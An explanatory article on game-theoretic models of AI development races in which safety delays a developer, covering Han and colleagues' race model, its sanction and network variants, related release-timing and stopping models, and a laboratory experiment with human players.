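# Safety as development delay in time-based AI race models

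## How safety can cost time instead of money or capability

An AI race model is a mathematical description of a contest in which several developers, which can be companies, laboratories or states, each want to build or release an advanced AI system before the others and decide how much care to take. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI. If the first powerful system will transform the world, every team has a reason to finish first, and to take fewer precautions if that helps.

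Skimping on safety helps a developer only if precautions have a downside, and modellers disagree about what that downside is. In some models the careful developer pays money, in others it has a weaker system, and in others it finishes later. The choice matters because a fee costs the same whatever rivals do, while the harm from finishing six months late depends on how far the rivals have progressed by then.

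### Money, capability or time

When safety costs money, a developer has to divide its budget. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on the pricing of computing power, agents split their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending sets the probability of a disaster, and performance spending sets how competitive the agent is against its peers. The cost of safety is then easy to shift, at least in theory, since anyone with money can cover it.

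In Armstrong and colleagues' own model, safety reduces capability. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. More safety lowers its score, and the highest score wins. The paper justifies this penalty on the grounds that strict technical standards slow development. But the game is static. Everyone chooses once and the model has no timeline, so a more careful team gets a lower score but is not delayed.

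When safety takes time, a careful developer can build an equally good system for the same money, but later. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), safe developers pay a cost in every round and also need more rounds. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) attributes both the cost and the delay to the effort and time it takes to comply with precautionary requirements.

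Safety's demands on time, money and capability overlap. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so how a firm splits its budget affects when it reaches AGI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that spending on responsible development may well speed development up somewhat, but still causes a relative delay if other uses of the same money would speed it up more.

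### Four forms of delay

In the most gradual form of delay, safety slows progress in every round. Han and colleagues assume that a safe developer needs W rounds to finish (the race length) and that an unsafe one moves s times as fast (the speed ratio). With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the safe developer takes 100 rounds and the unsafe one about 67. The gap grows with the race length and is only about three rounds at W = 10. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave human players the same choice, with Safe moving them one step per round and Unsafe one and a half.

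Speed can also vary continuously. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each set a speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full racing), and capability is the sum of past speeds. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab fixes the share of its computing power that goes into capability research. A lab that halves its share takes less than twice as long to reach a given level of capability, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

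With a fixed testing period, a firm chooses only whether to test. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) divides time into two periods. A firm either deploys its system in the first period or spends that period on beta testing and decides in the second whether to deploy. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with some probability. The delay gives the firm information about the system but does not repair it.

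When the developer chooses its release date, it can wait any length of time, and waiting improves the product. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary manuscript, assumes that quality rises with development time at a diminishing rate and that the harm from release falls as quality rises. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025), more research before deployment raises the chance that the system is safe. Some delay can also benefit the developer, since a better product is worth more to its owner.

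The last form is a permanent stop at a date each firm chooses. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has already built, and the danger comes from further development. The drawback of stopping is that the rival may continue and pull ahead. The rival may also continue for a while without knowing that the other firm has stopped. The time between a stop and others learning of it is the detection lag.

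### The basic concepts in one small game

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each either develops carefully or rushes. If they arrive together, each gets 50. If one arrives first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative and don't come from any published model.

The first-mover advantage is the extra payoff from arriving before the rival instead of tying, which is 30 here. The latecomer's payoff of 20 is the second-place payoff. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. Users generate data that improve the leader's model, a lab with better in-house models makes faster progress on the next version, and customers find it hard to switch once a system has learned their habits.

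If rushing carries a risk of failure that leaves the developer with nothing, and we assume for simplicity that the rival gains nothing from that failure, one developer's average payoffs are as follows.

| The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 20 |
| Rushes, 30% risk of failure | 56 | 35 |
| Rushes, 40% risk of failure | 48 | 30 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. At a 30% risk, if the rival is careful, a developer expects 56 from rushing and 50 from being careful. If the rival rushes, it expects 35 from rushing and 20 from being careful. Rushing is better either way, so the equilibrium is for both to rush. Each then expects 35, although each would have had 50 if both had been careful.

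At a 40% risk of failure there are two equilibria, one where both developers take care and one where both rush. A developer with a careful rival now prefers care (a payoff of 50 against 48), while a developer with a rushing rival still prefers to rush (30 against 20). Nash equilibrium alone does not determine which will occur, but the two strategies can be compared by risk dominance. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to play either. Against such an opponent, care has an average payoff of 35 and rushing 39, so rushing is risk-dominant even though both developers do better when both take care. In this game care becomes risk-dominant only when the risk of failure exceeds about 46%.

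Risk dominance matters most in evolutionary game theory, which replaces the calculating player with a population of players who copy what works. In Han and colleagues' version, a developer A compares its average payoff with that of another developer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where *f* stands for each one's payoff and β for how strongly payoffs guide imitation. With β at 0.1, a developer copies a rival who earns 10 more about 73% of the time, and a rival who earns the same half the time. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. Now and then somebody tries a different strategy at random. What the theorist wants to know is whether a lone careful newcomer is more likely to take over a population of rushers than a lone rusher is to take over a careful one. In a large population the risk-dominant strategy wins that comparison. This asks much less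 of developers than Nash equilibrium does, since nobody has to work out a best reply. It is harder to square with an industry that has only a handful of frontier laboratories, and the population is probably best read as a stand-in for how practices spread.

These models account for time by discounting later payoffs. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a payoff loses value with delay, so a payoff t years away is worth $e^{-rt}$ times its face value. At 10% a year, a payoff of 100 due in one year is worth about 90.5 today.

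A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year the monthly rates add up to 0.12, but the probability of disaster is about 11%, because the disaster can happen only once. A developer who would lose everything in the disaster discounts future payoffs more heavily because of the hazard. With a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard of 5% a year, it values a future payoff as if the discount rate were 15%. That holds only if waiting doesn't change the hazard. A delay that lowers the hazard improves the developer's chance of surviving to receive the payoff, which offsets at least some of the loss from waiting.

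Preemption means acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. Suppose a product starts out worth nothing and gains 10 a month in value until it reaches 100 in month ten, with no discounting. A firm without rivals would release it in month ten. Two firms that both plan to release in month ten expect 50 each, but if one releases a day earlier, it takes 80% of almost 100. Its rival can foresee this and plans to release a day before that, so the planned date keeps moving earlier. This stops when leading is no longer better than following. A follower can wait and collect 20% of a finished product, which is 20. A leader collects 80% of the product's value on the release date, which equals 20 when the product is worth 25, after two and a half months. This date, the earliest at which leading earns as much as following, is the preemption time. The product released then is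 worth a quarter of its finished value.

### What a delay costs

The time cost of safety is what a developer loses when developing safely makes it finish or release its system later. This cost has three parts, and the models include them in different combinations.

Part of the loss from delay comes from receiving the full prize later. With a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a six-month wait reduces the prize's present value by about 4.9, since $100 \times e^{-0.05}$ is about 95.1.

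Another part is interim revenue, the money that intermediate products bring in before anyone wins. If a developer earns 1 a month from such products and the delay takes them off the market, six months cost nearly 6. It is easy to count this loss twice. For example, an income of 10 a year forever, discounted at 10%, is worth 100 today. Postponing it by six months loses 4.9, which is also the value of the first six months of income, so adding the two would count the same loss twice. Interim revenue is therefore a separate item only when it comes on top of the prize, as in Han and colleagues' race, where developers earn something every round and the faster one takes the larger share. Gan counts only the final stake, not customer revenue. Fudenberg and Koh count only a stream of profits, with no final prize.

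The rest of the loss comes from falling behind in the race. If the same six-month delay turns a tie worth 50 into a second place worth 20, the developer loses 30, plus about 1 more from waiting half a year for the 20. When the winner is uncertain, delay lowers the developer's chance of winning. Gan models the prize as a lottery that favours earlier arrival. A delay that cut a developer's chance of winning 100 from one half to two fifths would lower its expected prize by 10.

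In this example, a developer loses six times as much by losing its place as by waiting, even if it is waiting for the full prize. The 30 that the careful developer gives up goes to its rival, whose share rises from 50 to 80, while the value lost by waiting goes to no one. The total loss therefore depends heavily on whether rivals also wait. A developer that delays unilaterally, while its rivals continue, loses about 31. Under a common delay of the same length, the developers stay tied, and each loses only about 2.4 from waiting for its 50.

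A developer's place in the race also does not fall smoothly as its delay grows. A developer with a one-year lead could take the six months, still finish first and collect 80, losing about 3.9 in value by waiting. With the same delay, a developer with a one-month lead could lose most of what it stood to gain. The loss from a six-month delay therefore depends on the gaps between rivals and on what the second to finish receives.

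The following cases are Han and colleagues' race model and its laboratory version, Qi's model of release dates, Choi and colleagues' model of the testing period, Tan's deployment race, Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, and the delays that developers have proposed or carried out together. The five models cover all four forms of delay. They differ on what second place is worth, whether a disaster ruins one developer or all of them, and how soon a rival notices restraint, so comparing them can show how much each assumption affects what a developer loses by delaying.

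## The idealised race in which unsafe developers finish sooner

Han and colleagues' race is the simplest of the models in which safety takes time, because the careful developer just moves more slowly in every round. The 2020 journal version has the word "idealised" in its title. The model is simple enough that a reader can follow the algebra on paper and see which assumption produces which result.

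### The rules of the race

Two developers race to be the first to dominate some field through AI. The race is W steps long. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which costs c and moves it one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it s steps. Together they also earn b per round from the market for intermediate products, which they share in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. If they finish together, they split the prize.

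In Han and colleagues' model, playing UNSAFE carries two risks. The first is that, in any round, others find out with probability $p_{fo}$ that the product is unsafe. Nobody then uses it and its developer earns nothing that round, but can still win the prize. The second is a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned, including the prize. A developer who is unsafe throughout suffers this setback with probability $p_r$, and one who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

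These are the payoffs from one round, for the developer in the row:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{SAFE} & \text{UNSAFE}\\ \hline \text{SAFE} & \pi_{11}=\frac{b}{2}-c & \pi_{12}=(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1}+p_{fo}\,b-c\\ \text{UNSAFE} & \pi_{21}=(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1} & \pi_{22}=(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}\end{array}$$

In most of the paper's examples, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. If nobody ever finds out about unsafe products, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer therefore earns more in any single round, whatever its rival does.

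Over the whole race a developer follows one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe explain themselves. Conditionally Safe plays SAFE in the first round and then copies whatever its rival did in the round before. To compare them, Han and colleagues divide what a developer earns in the whole race by the number of rounds the race lasts. With V standing for B/W, the prize spread over W rounds, the averages are:

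| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | $\frac{V}{2}+\pi_{11}$ | $\pi_{12}$ | $\frac{V}{2}+\pi_{11}$ |
| Always Unsafe | $(1-p_r)(sV+\pi_{21})$ | $(1-p_r)(\frac{sV}{2}+\pi_{22})$ | $(1-p_r)[sV+\pi_{22}+\frac{s}{W}(\pi_{21}-\pi_{22})]$ |
| Conditionally Safe | $\frac{V}{2}+\pi_{11}$ | $\pi_{22}+\frac{s}{W}(\pi_{12}-\pi_{22})$ | $\frac{V}{2}+\pi_{11}$ |

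An unsafe developer who beats a careful one collects the whole prize B in W/s rounds, or sV = sB/W per round. Two careful developers split the prize after W rounds, so each gets V/2 = B/(2W) per round. In the group's follow-up papers, the race ends at random and W is its average length. The payoffs for Always Safe and Always Unsafe stay the same, except that one of those papers drops the detection risk.

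The bottom row shows that a small delay is enough to lose the entire prize. A Conditionally Safe developer who meets an unsafe rival makes one step in the first round while the rival makes one and a half. Both then move at the same speed, so the gap stays at half a step, which is a third of a round.

### Two thresholds in a short race

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize divided by the number of rounds (B/W) is much larger than one round's market income (b). With W = 100, the prize comes to 100 per round and b is only 4, so the π terms are small enough to leave out of the algebra.

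Start with what would be best for the developers as a group. If everyone is careful, each averages B/2W. If everyone is unsafe, each averages s times as much, provided no setback occurs. Care is better for the group when

$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

Which behaviour spreads among imitators depends on risk dominance, so the next step is to add up what each strategy earns against a careful rival and against an unsafe one. A careful developer gets B/2W from the first and nothing from the second. An unsafe developer gets sB/W from the first and sB/2W from the second, again provided it avoids the setback. Care wins the comparison when

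$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right)=(1-p_r)\frac{3sB}{2W}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

The 3 comes from counting in half-prizes. The unsafe developer wins two half-prizes against a careful rival and one against an unsafe rival, while the careful developer wins one in total.

For s = 1.5 the thresholds are setback risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, safety is better for the group and also spreads. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads. Between the two, in the dilemma zone, everyone would gain from safety but imitation favours unsafe development. In their simulation of 100 developers with all three strategies, unsafe development dominated at a setback risk of 0.6 and the two careful strategies dominated at 0.9. Conditionally Safe has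 the same threshold as Always Safe here, because it notices the rival's speed a round too late.

With a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection, two careful developers each get an average payoff of 51 per round, and two unsafe ones each get about 31. When an unsafe developer faces a careful one, the unsafe developer averages 61 and the careful one 0.6. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both do worse than if both were careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

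The game does not remain a prisoner's dilemma all the way up to $p_r = 0.78$, a point that Han and colleagues don't make. Care becomes a best reply to a careful rival once B/2W exceeds (1 − p_r)sB/W, which happens when $p_r$ is above $1-1/(2s)$, or 0.67 for s = 1.5. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer that was sure its rival would be careful would want to be careful too. Developers in that range may need only assurance about each other, which is roughly what voluntary commitments are supposed to supply. Below 0.67 assurance isn't enough, because a developer gains more by being unsafe against a careful rival than by matching its care.

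More competitors make things worse. With N developers in a race the threshold for the group stays at 1 − 1/s, but care is selected only when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N\,H_N\,s},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$$

For five developers and s = 1.5, the second threshold is 0.94. It approaches 1 as N grows because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everybody else, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

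Han and colleagues also report that the short-race result holds if a setback hurts the careful rival too. Neither threshold changes, whatever fraction of its payoff the rival loses, even all of it. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because a careful developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize. A shared disaster can therefore only take away its market income, which is close to nothing in a short race. The variant doesn't include harm to anything the careful developer values outside the race.

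### How much the size of the delay matters

Shortening the delay that safety adds only partly reduces the problem in this model, which suggests that the delay is not the main disadvantage of developing safely. The table below applies the two formulas to different speed ratios with W = 100, a calculation that the paper does not contain.

| Speed ratio s | Rounds an unsafe developer needs | Safety is better for the group above | Safety is selected above |
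|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.01 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the careful developer finishes one round late in a race of a hundred. Imitation still favours unsafe development unless the chance of a ruinous setback is at least two in three. Cutting the delay from 33 rounds to one lowers that threshold only from 0.78 to 0.67. The threshold above which safe development is better for the group falls almost to zero. The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds, so it is wider with a tiny delay than with a large one.

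At exactly s = 1, the two developers tie, the prize splits evenly and the dilemma vanishes, apart from the safety cost c, which is negligible next to the prize. The selection threshold jumps from 0.67 to about zero. A careful developer's loss therefore comes mostly from falling behind in the race. The model includes no payoff for coming second, and adding one would directly lower the selection threshold.

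This also limits the advice one can draw from the model. Han and colleagues conclude that controlling development speed is essential in a short race. Speeding up safety procedures is a natural way to do that, but under these formulas it achieves little until the careful developer can keep pace with the unsafe one.

### Payoffs per round and payoffs in total

The innovation zone, by contrast, exists because Han and colleagues compare payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two careful ones but reach it in fewer rounds, so their average payoff is higher. With s = 1.5, each gets 75 per round instead of 50. This makes a setback risk of up to a third worth taking, even though the prize is no bigger.

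The comparison changes if it uses each developer's total payoff by the end (again, not a calculation from the paper). Leaving out market income, two careful developers get B/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)B/2 each. Any setback risk above zero then makes safety better for the group, and the innovation zone disappears. Including market income helps the unsafe pair slightly, because they save the safety cost. With the paper's numbers and W = 100, unsafe development is better for the group only while the setback risk is below 0.7%.

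Counting payoffs as totals also changes the condition for which strategy spreads. Safe development is risk-dominant when B/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)(B + B/2), which requires a setback risk p_r above two thirds. The dilemma zone then runs from about zero to 0.67 for every speed ratio s above 1. In the short race, the speed ratio matters only because it lets the unsafe developer finish first.

The right way of counting depends on what happens after a race ends. Per-round averages make sense if a developer who finishes one race can immediately start another of the same kind. In 200 rounds, careful developers would then finish two races and unsafe ones three, so the rate of winning prizes would be the right measure. This assumption fits a firm that releases one product after another, but it fits much less well when there is a single prize for dominating a field, which is how Han and colleagues describe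 B.

Discounting is a middle course, since an earlier prize is worth somewhat more even if there is only one. If the careful race takes three years, the unsafe one takes two, and developers discount at 10% a year, unsafe development is better for the group only while the setback risk is below about 10%. The careful race would have to last about twelve years, with the unsafe one still taking two-thirds as long, for that threshold to reach 33%. Per-round counting therefore amounts to assuming that developers are quite impatient or that races are quite long.

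The model's main warning, that imitation selects unsafe development over a wide range of risk, holds under either way of counting. The claim that regulators should leave low-risk races alone, or even encourage corner-cutting there, depends much more on using the per-round average.

### Long races and the case for taking risks

In a long race the prize is so distant that it hardly counts per round (B/W much smaller than b). Han and colleagues use W = 1,000,000, which brings the prize to 0.01 per round. Only the market income is left, and safety is better for the group when

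$$\pi_{11}>(1-p_r)\,\pi_{22}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_r>\frac{2c-b\,p_{fo}^2}{b\,(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

The threshold does not depend on the speed ratio. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, it is 0.5, due entirely to the safety cost. Two careful developers each pay 1 out of a market share of 2, so they keep half of what two unsafe developers earn. A careful developer in this race would finish more than 300,000 rounds behind an unsafe rival, but the delay has almost no effect on it beyond the loss of some market share along the way. The long race therefore in effect models safety as a monetary cost.

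Conditionally Safe does matter in this race. Without detection, it beats Always Unsafe once the setback risk exceeds 0.25, whereas Always Safe does so only above about 0.64. A Conditionally Safe developer matches an unsafe rival from the second round on, so it loses almost nothing over a million rounds. When two such developers meet, both stay safe.

This produces the opposite dilemma. At setback risks between 0.25 and 0.5, careful behaviour spreads although, by the model's measure, everybody would earn more by being unsafe. Detection adds to the dilemma. If unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being found out in each round, Always Safe beats Always Unsafe at any setback risk, yet the group would earn more from unsafe development when that risk is below 0.33. For such cases Han and colleagues recommend promoting "speedy innovation", for example by monitoring less. The journal version keeps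 the claim that some conditions call for promoting risk-taking over compliance with safety rules.

There are reasons to be cautious about the recommendation to relax monitoring. "Social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the developers and excludes customers and bystanders, so the recommendation rests on what developers would gain by escaping a cost of 1 per round. The threshold of 0.25 also depends on an odd feature of the payoff table, which exempts a Conditionally Safe developer with an unsafe rival from the setback even though that developer is itself unsafe in all rounds but one. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5, the point at which safety becomes better for the group, and that part of the reversed dilemma would disappear. Han and colleagues reach the same threshold in the variant where a disaster also ruins the rival.

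Whether a race counts as short or long depends on how the prize compares with the market income developers earn during the race. With the paper's numbers, no detection and a setback risk of 0.6, Conditionally Safe overtakes Always Unsafe at about 2,900 rounds (calculated from the payoff table). With a prize one-tenth the size, this would happen at about 290 rounds. Rounds have no set duration in the model, but 2,900 rounds would take about 55 years if each lasted a week and about eight years if each lasted a day.

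Writing for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that regulators should find out how long different AI races are likely to last, and that the races expected to end soonest are the most important to regulate. The first conclusion follows if the prize and market income stay fixed. The second is better supported, because a short race has a dilemma zone under either way of counting, and in that zone developers themselves would be better off with a rule.

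### Sanctions and rewards between developers

If careful developers lose because they are slower, one remedy is to let them change the speeds. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding two strategies to the short race without detection, both of which always play SAFE.

A punisher responds to an unsafe move by reducing its rival's speed by $s_\beta$ from the next round on, which also reduces its own speed by $s_\alpha$. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate, could work this way. A rewarder increases the speed of a rival who plays SAFE by $s_\beta$ and reduces its own by $s_\alpha$, for example by sharing knowledge and staff. Both strategies affect payoffs through who finishes first and when.

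If a punishment slows both sides equally, by at least the unsafe developer's speed, neither side ever finishes. The unsafe developer earns nothing and the punisher loses its safety cost c. Punishers still do well against each other, though, and they become risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

A smaller punishment leaves the unsafe developer ahead but makes it finish later, after r rounds. With $s_\alpha = s_\beta$, working through the payoffs gives

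$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r},\qquad r=\frac{W-s_\alpha}{s-s_\alpha}$$

as the condition for the punisher to prevail. Without punishment r is W/s and the formula returns to 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5 and W = 100, slowing both sides by half a step lowers the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.72. Slowing both by a full step, which brings the punisher itself to a standstill, lowers it to about 0.60.

These gains arise only because payoffs are averaged per round. A sanction of this size makes the unsafe developer take more rounds to finish, but it still wins the whole prize, so its total payoff is the same. A sanction changes the total only if it stops the unsafe developer or lets the careful one finish first. If punishing doesn't slow the careful developer, finishing first at s = 1.5 requires cutting the unsafe developer's speed by slightly more than half a step per round. If punishing slows the careful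 developer by 0.1, the cut has to exceed about 0.6.

Han and colleagues find that when punishment is this effective, punishers displace unsafe developers even in the innovation zone, where the model rates unsafe development as better for everyone. They call this over-regulation. How serious a problem it is depends on whether one accepts the innovation zone. A sturdier finding is that punishment can reduce unsafe development even when it slows the punisher as much as the punished developer. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment usually has to harm the punisher much less than the punished, but here equal slowing can work because losing speed hurts a developer who is about to win much more than one who has already lost.

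Rewards work less directly. Two rewarders who meet speed each other up, and they prevail against unsafe developers when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

so a reward helps only if it gives more speed than it costs. There is also a free-rider problem. An Always Safe developer who meets a rewarder accepts the extra speed, gives nothing back and wins the race, so rewarders never become common. They still have an effect, because they can displace unsafe developers and then give way to Always Safe ones, after which the unsafe return and the cycle starts again.

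Punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did over most of the dilemma zone. Rewards did better only when they greatly slowed the giver but sped up the recipient much more, for instance by 1.5 and 3 respectively. Two careful developers rewarding each other would then move two and a half times as fast as either could alone. The advantage of rewards is that they never reduced unsafe development in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and sanctions when the risk is known to be high. When both strategies were available, punishers crowded out rewarders because punishers accept rewards without giving any.

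The same reservation about counting applies even more strongly here. Two careful developers who progress faster reach their shared prize sooner, but the prize is no larger, and a rewarder helps no one while racing an unsafe rival. Measured in total payoffs, the reward would therefore leave the selection threshold at two thirds, the same as without it.

### Developers with unequal connections

So far, every developer has been equally likely to meet every other. Real firms differ in how many markets they compete in and how many others watch them. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the race on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Each developer races only against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races and sometimes copies a neighbour who earns more. They compared only Always Safe and Always Unsafe, leaving out Conditionally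 Safe.

On a regular grid, where each developer has four or eight neighbours, the results were almost the same as in a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have only a few, unsafe development became rarer in the short race's dilemma zone but didn't disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours tended to be connected to each other.

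The effect disappeared when the simulation divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours. This suggests that the hubs, the highly connected developers, are responsible, since they earn a lot by taking part in many races and others copy them. A rough calculation (not from the paper) shows how this could favour safety. At a setback risk of 0.5, a hub with 30 careful neighbours averages 1,500 per round if it is careful and 2,250 if it is unsafe. But its neighbours imitate success, and once they have all turned unsafe, the unsafe hub's payoff falls to 1,125. A careful hub with careful imitators keeps its 1,500. A hub's payoff therefore comes to depend on the behaviour its neighbours copy from it, unlike that of an average developer in a mixed population.

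Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the short race, this led many of the others to develop safely in the dilemma zone, at a setback risk of 0.5. In the innovation zone, at a risk of 0.1, unsafe development declined only gradually. They argue that a regulator who doesn't know the risk could therefore focus on a few leading developers without sacrificing much innovation.

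Making hubs develop safely was more likely to go too far in long races. Fixing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, as safe was enough in most runs to make everyone safe, even when unsafe development would have been better by the model's measure. Without this intervention, hubs in long races tended towards unsafe development whether or not it was better for the group, and unequal networks sometimes had more unsafe development than well-mixed populations, even at risks where safety was preferable.

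The mechanism requires a hub that takes part in many separate races, each with its own prize, and has smaller neighbours who copy it. This could describe a large company selling AI products in many fields. It is a rather poor description of a handful of laboratories racing for one prize, because a lab that commits to safety loses the only race and its rivals have no reason to imitate it.

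## A laboratory experiment in which people play the race

In Han and colleagues' race model, developers follow fixed strategies and copy whoever earns more. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* is a project to test such models on people paid according to their choices. As part of that project, Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race into a short online game between pairs of strangers.

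### The rules and the incentives

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant took the role of a company in a "technological race" against one anonymous competitor. In every round both chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. The speeds (one step for Safe, one and a half for Unsafe) and the round payoffs, in experimental units, are those of Han and colleagues' race without the risk of detection:

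| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had no finishing line. It lasted at least five rounds and ended with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Participants were told the average was ten, an arithmetic error that the researchers noticed only when they analysed the data. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. A hundred units were worth £2, and participants also received a flat fee of £2.

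As in Han and colleagues' model, players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings, and the risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. But in the experiment, only winners and tied players faced this risk. Losers kept their round payoffs no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

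Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, which is half the prize plus a payoff of 1 per round. Two who always choose Unsafe get 68 each if no setback occurs. Allowing for setbacks, they can expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. The pair does better if both choose Safe once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, so only the two higher-risk groups faced a clear dilemma.

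### The preregistered hypotheses

The data supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered (published before collecting any data). They had expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Unsafe made up 56% of choices from the second round on in both groups, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 1 after correction for multiple comparisons.

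They had also expected a participant's attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure it, they had each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, from a certain 28 units to a gamble paying either 2 or 70. This choice did not significantly predict behaviour in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the two (p = 0.79). The team includes both original researchers, so this is a check on the calculations rather than an independent replication.

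Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour in the first two groups differed from their model's predictions. From the second round on, its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the 60% group (p = 0.027) and the 90% group (p = 0.016). The caption that reports these tests has the direction of the difference reversed.

Risk may well explain this difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The researchers ran the groups one after another, from June 2024 to July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the maximum risk had no significant effect on choices after the first round.

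### The rival's last move, the lead and the first round

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how choices depended on the course of the race, using exploratory analyses, which are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The main one is a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The table compares the fullest version of this regression with the preregistered one, which allows each pair of players to have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe was more likely.

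| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Main regression | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step of lead over the rival | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Participant chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Participant's lead, if they chose Unsafe in the last round (added to the second row) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |
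| Participant chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |

Choosing Unsafe is most clearly associated with the rival's last move. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Under the model, a participant who would choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both players chose Safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead. The coefficient is less than half as large in the preregistered regression, where it just misses significance. Some of the association may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other. But a pair can also become generally unsafe because one player's early Unsafe choice led the other to choose Unsafe, and the preregistered regression would then count part of a real effect as a difference between pairs.

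The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, when being a full step behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. It is significant only when the regression includes the first-round choice (without it, p = 0.113). Adding up the interaction terms, which the paper does not do, gives coefficients of about −0.08 per step of lead when only the rival had chosen Unsafe, +0.17 when only the participant had, and +0.21 when both had. In those last two cases, the player in front is more likely to choose Unsafe. In the regressions without interactions, the coefficient on the lead is slightly positive.

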